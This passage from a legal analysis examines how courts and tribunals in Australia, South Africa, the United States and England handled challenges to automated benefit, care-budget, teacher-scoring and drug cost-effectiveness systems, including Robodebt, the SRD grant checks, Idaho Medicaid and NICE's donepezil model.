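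Lyons and colleagues warned that individual appeals may never reveal a bias in a system as a whole. The Robodebt appeals did reveal the system's fault, but only to tribunal members who could not change the scheme, recipients who had already won, and a department that wanted to keep the scheme. The 424 cases are about one for every 1,000 people affected. Most of the others cannot have reached the tribunal, because it decides so few cases a year.

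### Amato and the government's concession

Recipients could also ask the Federal Court to rule that a debt was unlawful. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that Australian courts can rule on the meaning of a statute only when there is a "matter" before them, a dispute about someone's immediate rights or liabilities. Officials designing a program therefore cannot ask a court to check their reading of the law. The requirement also lets a department avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt of anyone who sues and then arguing that nothing remains to decide.

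In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department then recalculated the debt as zero. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards an alleged debt of more than A$2,000. After she sued, the department found that she owed almost nothing, but the dispute was harder to dismiss because the government had taken her money.

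The government conceded on 27 November 2019, and the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that the demand for payment was not valid because an official could not have been satisfied on the material available that Amato owed the debt. Carney had made the same point two years and eight months earlier. A few days before conceding, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

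The court never heard full argument, and its orders concerned one woman. But because the concession was public and applied equally to anyone whose debt rested only on an average, the department could no longer treat each complaint as a problem with one person's records. Hundreds of tribunal decisions had not had that effect. Lawyers were already preparing a class action for other recipients.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million, and later that year it agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle the class action. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement in 2021, was scathing about the scheme, but he thought the material before him contained little to show that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

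### What the Royal Commission could see

A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. Holmes's commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times. In the American census case, 12,000 pages had been enough to discredit a minister's stated reason. The error in the Australian scheme had been plain from a single file, and the commission used its larger search to establish how the scheme had begun, who had received warnings about it, and why it had lasted.

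Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. In a statement issued the same day, titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted her conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section to checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including government lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, examined the scheme in 2017 and criticised its letters, but did not settle whether it was lawful.

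The 2014 legal advice showed that lawyers on the department's own side had doubted the method, which raised the question of why officials later built and defended it. Without the advice, an observer could think that officials had misunderstood the law until Amato's lawyers corrected them. Recipients could not have learned of the advice from their letters, and the tribunal could cancel a debt without it. Members of the class action used the inquiry's evidence to seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

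Some findings stayed secret for longer because Holmes had put her referrals of individuals for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had received some of the referrals, reported on its own investigation. Independent MP Kate Chaney responded that there was no longer any justification for withholding the chapter and called for its immediate release (Chaney, 2026). WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the governments involved, reported later that month that the released chapter named five public officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Holmes had referred Morrison because he had not made "obvious" inquiries about the averaging plan. The public learned this more than ten years after the scheme began, whereas the tribunal had identified the error within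 two years.

### Bank and database checks in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. The grant was R350 a month and is now R370 (about US$23). Twala (2025), the High Court judge who later reviewed the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, recorded that more than 16 million people benefited in its early stages. Under rules adopted in 2022, people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency could run two automated checks on their answers.

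The first compares an applicant's details with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. A match may lead to refusal even if the entry is out of date. A man who lost his job a year ago may still be listed as employed in the unemployment insurance database. The government accepted in court that these databases were unreliable because officials did not update them regularly, but suggested that applicants should keep their own details current. Twala called it absurd to give applicants that duty.

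The second check covers deposits into the applicant's bank account. If they exceed R624 in a month, the agency treats the applicant as having sufficient means. Suppose a woman with no income receives R800 from her sister to buy school uniforms for the sister's children. She loses the grant for that month, although none of the money is hers to live on. The check does not account for why someone paid the money or whether relatives share the account. If the two checks conflict, the bank check prevails.

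Robodebt's program assigned real earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the South African bank check assigns real deposits to the wrong category. The arithmetic may be perfect in both cases, but the error is treating an easily obtained figure as if it settled the legal question.

The size of the problem is uncertain. Between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in successful applicants to the digital process. But the rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks may not explain the whole fall. After another organisation, Black Sash, sued in 2022, the government agreed to raise the limit to R624.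 The settlement made more people formally eligible but left the checks in place.

The organisations that challenged the checks relied on a 2021 research report suggesting that outdated unemployment data could cause 35% of eligible people (4.5 million out of 13 million) to be wrongly rejected. This figure was an estimate for an earlier version of the scheme, not a count of proven mistakes. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and 8.3 million were approved. Some of the other 5.7 million were presumably ineligible, but nobody has established how many.

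### An appeal that repeats the check

Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal that the minister appointed. The regulations barred them from submitting evidence or information that they had not given the agency when they applied, and the application form had no place for extra documents. So the woman with the R800 deposit could not send her sister's message explaining what the money was for, and the man on the old unemployment database could not send a dismissal letter.

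Roberts (2026), reporting on the later appeal hearing, described how appeals repeat the same checks. The applicants in the court case said that the databases had a 33% error rate and that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals. They called these figures, which come only from their side, a "massive red flag". The government could not use the high rejection rate to show that the first decisions were accurate, because an appeal that puts the same facts through the same check will usually give the same answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

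An Australian recipient who found her payslips could win her appeal, but the South African rules prevented appellants from using equivalent evidence. The South African tribunal therefore could not learn what the computer had missed, even though the appeal was nominally a merits appeal. The appeal also could not help the 10% to 15% of successful applicants who were not paid in a given month, because they had no refusal to appeal against.

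By the court hearing, the government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence. The National Treasury, South Africa's finance ministry, argued that a wider appeal would deal with wrongful exclusions and conflicts between the two checks. Twala was not persuaded, because applicants would still have to wait too long. A correction several months later is of limited help to a person who needs this month's grant for food.

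### The High Court's ruling

In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, began a challenge in the High Court in Pretoria. They asked the court to strike down the rules, not to grant particular applications. The Institute reported that 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits (sworn written statements). Between them, the affidavits described outdated database entries, deposits that were not income, lack of access to smartphones, and approved grants that never arrived.

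Each applicant knew only her own refusal, but the judge could read the affidavits together and see that different people had met the same obstacles, which the individual appeals could not show. The government did not answer the affidavits in detail, so Twala treated the evidence of database errors as uncontested. Together with the agency's own reports, which had described the bank check as a blunt instrument, this evidence made it unnecessary to inspect the software.

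The judge also did not have the full file behind the regulations. The organisations had not used the procedure that requires an authority to produce the record of its decision, and the Treasury complained that this had denied the government a chance to give its reasons. Twala replied that it had filed several rounds of affidavits and could have explained itself in any of them. That reply is fair to the organisations, but because they had not used the procedure, the case went ahead without the sort of internal correspondence that decided the census case.

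On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled largely for the organisations. He held that "income" meant money received regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" did not include occasional help from relatives. He found the database and bank checks unreasonable because they excluded people who met the legal test. He also rejected the online-only application process and the limit that tied payments to the annual budget. But he found nothing wrong with the application form's questions about gifts and other money, which the organisations had also objected to.

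Twala also found a hidden reason for the checks. He concluded that the government, which said they existed to prevent fraud and mistaken payments, was using them with an "ulterior purpose" of excluding eligible people to save money. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were eligible, but no more than 10.5 million received the grant. It had also argued that a narrower definition of income would increase the cost by up to R60 billion a year. He thought the purpose was clear if officials kept a check that they knew was inaccurate and its errors kept spending within budget.

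This evidence is weaker than the emails in the census case. It shows that the government knew the checks excluded eligible people and benefited financially from the result, but a government may introduce a check for another reason and then tolerate its errors because fixing them is expensive. Twala did not always distinguish purpose from effect, as when he wrote that the ulterior purpose of the online application "has the result of reducing the uptake". Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) quoted a more direct statement about officials using barriers to stay within budget, but that statement comes from the part of the judgment that sets out the organisations' argument. The finding that the checks were unreasonable does not depend on motive, so it would stand even if an appeal court rejected the findings about motive.

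### The appeal to the Supreme Court of Appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, citing the "complexity and seriousness" of the case, allAfrica reported. The Treasury argued in its appeal papers that he had mistaken the grant for a general anti-poverty programme and wrongly assumed that the state should budget for about 18 million people, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

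The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government warned that the High Court's orders could cost up to R139 billion a year. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reported that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the agency's kiosks and other help were enough. The agency's lawyer said staff at free call centres could help applicants, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026).

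The court reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reported that the Department of Social Development later told members of parliament it could not finalise a permanent income support policy until the ruling. About 8 million people receive the current grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. Under South African law an appeal ordinarily suspends the order it challenges, so Twala's ruling did not by itself end the checks. The case took 18 months to reach a High Court judgment and had lasted more than three years by the appeal hearing.

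### Why individual corrections did not change the systems

Legal scholars have argued that individual litigation is poorly suited to addressing faults in automated systems. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (2020), Ng, O’Sullivan and colleagues used Robodebt as an example of a system-wide fault that public law should be able to address as a whole, while also protecting each person's rights. Huggins also doubts that judges can deal with systemic problems through the cases that happen to reach them.

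*Amato* complicates this argument, because one woman's case did stop an automated system. It could do so because the department applied the same faulty rule to everyone. Once the government accepted that an average could not prove Amato's debt, it had no good basis for using an average to prove anyone else's. The step missing between 2017 and 2019 was a duty to apply a tribunal's reasoning to other cases, or at least to publish it. Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations aimed to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions, according to The Canberra Times.

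The South African bank check has a fault of this kind, since a ruling on the meaning of "income" applies to every deposit. The database check is different because, if a man proves that his unemployment record is a year out of date, the agency can correct it without learning which other entries are wrong. A court would need many such cases, or an audit of the databases, to see that the problem was widespread. The 79 affidavits showed that the errors were not isolated, but not how many people the databases had wrongly excluded.

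Money also affected what each government did with the information it had. Australia had adopted Robodebt to save billions, and by treating each tribunal decision as a single case, it preserved the savings it expected from the others. In South Africa, a more accurate test could add millions of people to the grant. The Australian government could stop averaging and refund what it had taken, but the South African agency must still decide each month who qualifies, so it needs another method if it loses the bank check.

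The wider appeal that the South African government has offered would let the woman with the R800 deposit explain that the money was for school uniforms, and perhaps recover that month's R370. But the agency checks bank accounts every month, so if her sister sent money again, the agency would count it as hers and she would have to appeal again.

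## Expert testing of care budgets and teacher scores in American courts

Robodebt and the South African bank check applied simple rules, but governments in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston used formulas that the people affected could not have worked out themselves. Idaho cut the care budgets of disabled adults and called its formula a trade secret until a judge ordered the state to hand it over. Arkansas cut hours of home care with a sorting program adopted without adequate public notice. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's software that the district could not inspect. The challengers won something in each dispute, but only those in Idaho persuaded a court that the formula was unreliable.

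### Due process without proof of error

The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes benefits that a person already receives and, for many public employees, their jobs. A *substantive* due process claim challenges the decision or policy itself as irrational. A *procedural* claim challenges how the government reached the decision, for example because it didn't explain its reasons or gave the person no real chance to answer them.

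Judges apply *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh what she stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, the likely value of a further safeguard, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. Because the test concerns the risk of a mistake, she does not have to prove that one happened. This matters when a government keeps its calculation secret, because she can show that she has no way to check the calculation even when she can hardly show that it is wrong.

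### How Idaho calculated a care budget

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for care at home for some disabled adults who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. In Idaho's scheme, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities each had an annual budget that capped spending on their services.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how care budgets were calculated. An assessor interviewed the participant, usually with a relative or guardian, and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor then copied the answers into a spreadsheet, which added or subtracted a dollar amount for each one. One participant, K.C., had a budget that started at $24,476.75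 for 2011–12. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94. It adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way.

The dollar amounts came from a statistical model. Eppink (2023), the participants' lawyer, told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* that a state employee had used software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. The amounts therefore reflected what people with similar answers had spent, not necessarily what they needed.

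Budgets fell sharply after the state re-ran the model and revised its formulas. One man's budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. A woman in a rural area lost 21% of her budget, which threatened the round-the-clock help she needed to take her medication or escape a wildfire.

Participants could see that their budgets had fallen, but the notices did not explain why. A participant whose budget fell because the formula had changed might have guessed that the assessor now thought her more capable, and might have gathered evidence to prove otherwise.

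### How Idaho lost its trade-secret claim

Eppink wrote to ask the state how it turned assessments into budgets. The state's lawyers replied that this was a trade secret. Trade secret law normally protects information that a business keeps from its competitors, but Idaho's own staff had written this formula for a public programme, and the state had no obvious competitor.

In early 2012 Eppink helped 13 people sue in federal court, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose its system. In an interview for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink recalled the judge ruling on the spot at the hearing that the state could not cut someone's care by $20,000 for a secret reason without blatantly violating due process. The system was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with its formulas in hidden cells.

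The court's *Preliminary Injunction* listed versions of the budget calculator dated from November 2007 to May 2011, including two made four days apart. It also required the state to restore the earlier budgets until it could write a notice that the court would approve. The state appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court disagreed and held that the state had to explain in its notices why a budget had gone down.

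The two sides later settled the question of access to the formula. The US District Court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) confirmed a right to inspect and copy the state's budget-setting information, including electronic records. The state could alter or redact this information only to protect identities or legal privilege. The judgment did not cover a copyrighted assessment booklet, which the parties had left for the judge to rule on.

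### What the data behind the formula showed

The spreadsheet showed how Idaho calculated a budget, but not whether the dollar amounts in it were sound. To find out, the participants' lawyers used *depositions*, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Eppink asked one official after another how the state got from an assessment to a budget. Each named a colleague who would know, until the referrals led back to officials Eppink had already questioned.

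Derrick Snow, the state's principal research analyst, gave the most useful answers. The state started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, such as one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 because the others lacked essential assessment answers. The state did not investigate why at the time. The judge, Lynn Winmill, wrote that 66% of the original records had gone unused, but by his own figures the share was 79%.

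Idaho replied that the final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. One could learn a good deal about 3,600 people from a random sample of 733, but the state had not lost its records at random. Snow found that the Caldwell region was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in local record-keeping. If people there had different needs or paid different prices, a formula built mainly on other people's records would fit them badly. Winmill also took the many known errors as evidence of unknown ones and of poor quality control.

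The participants hired a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid money and an expert on developmental disability. Eppink told Stanley that these experts found fundamental flaws in how the formula was built. Winmill did not settle that argument, because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct the formula. He found the formula unreliable without having to choose between them, relying mostly on Snow's evidence and other officials' admissions. The outside experts probably helped the lawyers recognise what those admissions meant.

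The state's own estimates damaged its case. A programme manager thought that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and Snow put the figure at up to 10%. Idaho answered that the average participant spent less than their budget, but that may be true even if hundreds of participants had too little to live on safely. Winmill also noted that before the state abolished reconsideration by hand, officials had increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates how often the formula failed, since the people who asked for reconsideration presumably had the best reason to complain.

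Nobody knows how many budgets were too low, because the state never counted them. It also knew it should update the formula each year but did not. The lawsuit exposed the formula's faults, but the programme manager said that officials, who had intended to test it regularly, had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it while the case continued.

### The booklet that participants could not use

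Winmill ruled in March 2016, four years after the participants sued. He held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He said he was not requiring perfection. A good appeal process might have caught the formula's mistakes, but the state's process could not reliably do so.

A participant's appeal went first to a programme manager, who could raise the budget only for "health and safety". No rule defined that phrase, and the manager did not have to give reasons for a refusal. A hearing officer could later send the case back but could not change the budget. Many participants could not have prepared an appeal without help, and almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. The manager admitted she knew of nothing the state did to make sure people without help could appeal.

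Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing. It ran to about 20 pages and covered skills such as copying a circle, saying one's last name and controlling one's bowels. The assessor scored each item, transferred the scores by hand to separate worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, because the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that copies would reduce sales and help people prepare for the test.

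Because of this secrecy, a participant could not prove that the assessor had recorded a wrong answer, even after the state disclosed the formula showing how much each answer was worth. Winmill weighed the publisher's interest against the risk of mistakes, as *Mathews* requires, and decided for the participants. A court order limiting who saw the relevant pages could protect the publisher without a ban. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for access to the booklet, help with appeals, a definition of "health and safety", and a better formula with regular testing.

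The state then chose a replacement assessment whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. According to Eppink, the publisher was selling the manual on its website for $130. The US District Court for the District of Idaho noted that the participants' lawyers already had a copy. The ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023) reported another judge's ruling that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic".

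Early analysis had also suggested that the new system would give 23% of people in one group budgets that only "somewhat" met their needs, and another 23% budgets that did not meet them at all. The state meanwhile kept using the old tool, but participants could revert to the budget they had before it if that was higher, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) recorded that officials were still holding public updates on a replacement in September 2025. The participants had obtained the formula within weeks of suing but still had no replacement more than 13 years later.

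### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas also pays for home care through Medicaid, and measures it in hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explains that until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided the hours of care. The state then introduced an assessment with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided the hours. From 2016 the nurse asked the same questions, but a program used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, which determined the hours. The nurse could no longer adjust the hours for anything the grouping ignored.

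In one case, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the program reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". This was literally true, since a missing foot has no sores or infections, but the program wrongly treated it as a sign that the patient needed less help. A nurse who saw the patient would be unlikely to make that mistake. The case shows that the program could produce an absurd result, but not how often it did, or whether the error lay in the code or in the design of the questions.

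Seven people sued in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). A cut of that size would take someone from 56 hours a week, the old maximum in one of the state's programmes, to about 32. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system in November 2017. The size of the cut showed how much the claimants could lose while they waited for a ruling, but it did not prove that the program was wrong, since the nurses might have been generous.

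The state eventually lost on 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the Department of Human Services had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules that allowed the program, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). He barred the department from using the program until it adopted those rules properly. Because this ground did not depend on whether the program was accurate, the claimants could win on it without inspecting any code. Even a badly coded program could have survived this challenge if the department had given proper notice.

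Their victory was therefore fragile. The department proposed an emergency rule allowing the program, and a committee of legislators approved it later that week. The department was then held in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the order in April 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted the dissenting chief justice, who thought the department had evaded Griffen's ruling by "running to the legislature".

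The state could not easily return to having nurses set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that in June 2018 a federal official told the state it could not let nurses set the hours at their discretion, because the agency would not approve a "subjective methodology". The agency objected to human judgment in general and had not compared the nurses' mistakes with the computer program's in this dispute. Public notice might have helped, because people who use home care could have pointed out problems before the state depended on the computer program.

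### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by *value-added* scores, which are meant to measure how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. The district bought the scores from SAS, a software company. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith outlined the calculation in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its *standard error*, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

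Suppose a teacher's pupils fall three points short of average progress. If the standard error is two points, her index is −1.5 and the district rates her "below" average. If it is 1.4 points, her index is about −2.1 and she is rated "well below". An index between −1 and 1 counts as no detectable difference from average. The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall in different bands even though there is no meaningful difference between them.

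In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20% to 25% of these teachers left in each of the next few years. The union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination hearing, so no hearing officer tested their scores.

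The teachers could see their scores, a general account of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them. They could not see the program, and SAS would not show it to the district either. When the teachers' lawyers asked for the code during the case, the district replied that the code was a trade secret and not in its possession. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so.

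### Why nobody could reproduce a score

An opposing expert would normally test such a calculation by *replication*, running the same data through the same method to see whether the answer is the same. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. He said this would require SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. It would also require other people's data, because each score depended on comparisons with pupils across the state.

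A failed replication does not prove that the original score is wrong. If an expert gets −1.6 where SAS got −2.1, either SAS made a mistake or the expert missed one of its rules, and he cannot tell which without seeing the rules. The district admitted that mistakes could occur and that teachers who tried to calculate their own scores would fail. It told them it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too.

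Smith relied on *Banks*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court held that this denied them due process, even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director and had not shown that the tests were wrong. Smith thought the teachers were in a similar position, and that the district could not take away their jobs because of a score while denying them any way to check it.

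The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but saw no need to make the company disclose anything. If a public body bases important decisions about jobs on secret software that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The Idaho case had not raised this problem, because Winmill could order the state to disclose a spreadsheet that it owned. Houston's district did not have the code, but it was free to stop using the scores.

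Smith rejected the teachers' other claims. The teachers argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to have any rational connection with good teaching. But one of their own experts accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The scores could therefore be lawful even if they were poor evidence of good teaching. Smith's procedural ruling concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own method, and he did not need to decide whether it had.

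This is quite different from Winmill's view that an unreliable formula itself violated due process. The two judges sat in different parts of the country, and neither was bound by the other's rulings. They also had different evidence, since Winmill knew how the state had built its formula and that its own officials expected it to fail hundreds of people.

The Houston case may also have involved a hidden reason. The teachers said the district made principals adjust their classroom ratings to match the value-added scores. If so, a teacher whose principal said she taught badly might really have lost marks because of the software. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the facts in dispute. But he dismissed the claim without deciding whether the allegation was true, because the teachers had brought it under equal protection law, where it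 did not fit.

In May 2017, about three years after the teachers sued, Smith refused the district's request to dismiss the procedural claim without a trial. The district had already ended its contract with SAS but was still considering similar scores. In the settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT. Nobody has established whether any of the disputed scores was wrong.

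### What the challengers could prove, and what it cost

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) quotes two legal scholars, Coglianese and Lehr, who thought the only meaningful way to find errors was probably a proceeding that fully explored an algorithm and its data. The Idaho case supports their view, particularly on the data. An expert could not have learned from the spreadsheet that a region was underrepresented or that the state had discarded most of its records. The participants' lawyers needed the records and an analyst who would answer questions about them.

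Access also affected what a judge could order. Winmill knew enough about the formula's faults to require better data and regular testing. Smith knew only that teachers could not check their scores, which was a reason to stop using the scores but did not show how to improve them. The Arkansas claimants proved a fault in how the department had made its rules, and the department could respond by making new rules for the same program.

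Eppink first told Stanley that the three Idaho experts probably cost $50,000, and later said they cost more than $40,000. His team's lawyers and paralegals also spent more than 2,000 hours winning the ruling and reaching a settlement. Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 in lawyers' fees while the case was still going on. The state had objected to some of the fees, including those for investigating the formula, but he found that understanding the formula had been crucial to the participants' success. He awarded only $481.46 for other costs, so the payment apparently did not cover the experts. Houston's school district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

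The Idaho man whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000 lost $18,000 worth of care a year. The experts alone cost more than twice that, so hiring them for his own case would have made little sense. He could benefit from their work because the lawsuit covered about 4,000 people. Similarly, the Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members. Even so, Eppink called it a "lucky coincidence" that his clients had found him when he was a legal aid lawyer with time to take their case.

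## Disclosure of algorithms in English judicial review

Unlike the lawyers in Idaho, a claimant in an English judicial review can't normally obtain an authority's spreadsheet or question its officials under oath. She relies mainly on the authority's duty of candour and on whatever she found out before she sued. English judges have held several times that an authority acted unlawfully by withholding a calculation. In later disputes over facial recognition and visa software, the authority either lacked the important information or settled before a judge could rule.

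### What a claimant needs before she can sue

A claimant needs the court's permission to bring a judicial review, and has to show an arguable case to get it. The time limit is usually three months, but it is six weeks for some planning decisions and 30 days for some public contracts. Within that time, the claimant may have to discover that software was involved, learn roughly how it works, and find an expert who can say what might be wrong with it.

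Disclosure is unlikely to help a claimant who does not yet have evidence that the authority's account may be inaccurate. In *Tweed*, a 2006 case from Northern Ireland, Lord Bingham said the process could be "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". Sales explains that judges have generally refused to order disclosure to contradict an authority's evidence unless something already before them suggests that the evidence may be inaccurate. American challengers face a similar problem under *Overton Park*, because they need some evidence before they can obtain more.

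The rules on other evidence are a little more generous. *Powis* (1981) allows evidence of what material the decision-maker had, whether it followed the right procedure, whether it was biased, and whether facts existed on which its power depended. Tomlinson and colleagues note that judges have been willing to go beyond this list. Experts may give evidence only if the court reasonably needs it, but in a 2018 case brought by the Law Society, the High Court accepted that it might need an expert where a claimant alleged "a serious technical error" in the authority's reasoning. A coding mistake would seem to qualify, but the claimant would have to know enough to allege it.

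In challenges to software, Sales would therefore apply the duty of candour before the claim begins. A 2022 High Court ruling gives this some support, but he describes the point as debated. An authority that breaches the duty may have to pay costs, which is a weak deterrent if nobody discovers the breach.

### A working copy of NICE's cost model

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the health service in England and Wales on which treatments were worth their cost. In 2006 it restricted the use of donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that Eisai sold as Aricept, and did not recommend it for patients with mild disease. NICE based this advice on a computer model of the drug's costs and benefits.

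The model's result was a cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life in full health or its equivalent. Longworth and Wailoo (2009) reported in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* that, in the model, giving donepezil to a patient with mild disease cost an extra £3,913 and gained the patient 0.061 of a QALY, or about 22 days in full health. The cost per QALY was therefore £63,749. The High Court later recorded in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2009) that NICE generally accepted treatments costing up to about £20,000 per QALY and seldom recommended one above £30,000.

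NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model, so the company could see the numbers but could not change them and rerun the model. Eisai went to court in January 2007, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. That August, the High Court found that NICE had breached anti-discrimination law, but rejected the argument that withholding a working copy was unfair.

The Court of Appeal disagreed about the working copy in May 2008. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the court reasoned that the model was central to NICE's decision and that Eisai could not test its reliability without running it. NICE said the model was confidential, but the government had paid a university to build it for this purpose, the contract did not require secrecy, and the read-only copy already contained all the relevant information. NICE's concerns about extra time and cost did not persuade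 the judges either. Like the Houston teachers, Eisai won without showing that the calculation was wrong.

### What the test of the model found

In October 2008, NICE was refused permission to appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court. It released working models the following month. Five organisations sent comments, including Eisai and the Alzheimer's Society, and NICE asked Longworth and Wailoo of the University of Sheffield to assess the comments. They agreed that the models needed four corrections.

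One mistake was to treat a rate as a probability. If patients move into full-time care at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that a given patient moves within the year is about 39%, not 50%, because the rate applies only to patients who have not yet moved. The two numbers are almost equal when the rate is low, and correcting this mistake hardly changed the results.

The models also ignored the first six months of treatment when reducing the value of later costs and benefits. Another formula gave treated patients a bonus for staying out of full-time care, but calculated it from the number of *untreated* patients who had done so. Correcting these two errors made donepezil look slightly better value.

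The remaining correction had the largest effect. The models picked each simulated patient's age and sex at random, as if doctors would not know them, and averaged the results. Longworth and Wailoo instead calculated separate results by age. With all four corrections, donepezil for mild disease cost £77,464 per QALY at age 64, £67,408 at 70 and £51,660 at 74. For moderate disease, the original figure of £31,550 became £36,334, £41,041 and £28,561. (The report's own summary gives the original figure as £35,500, apparently by mistake.)

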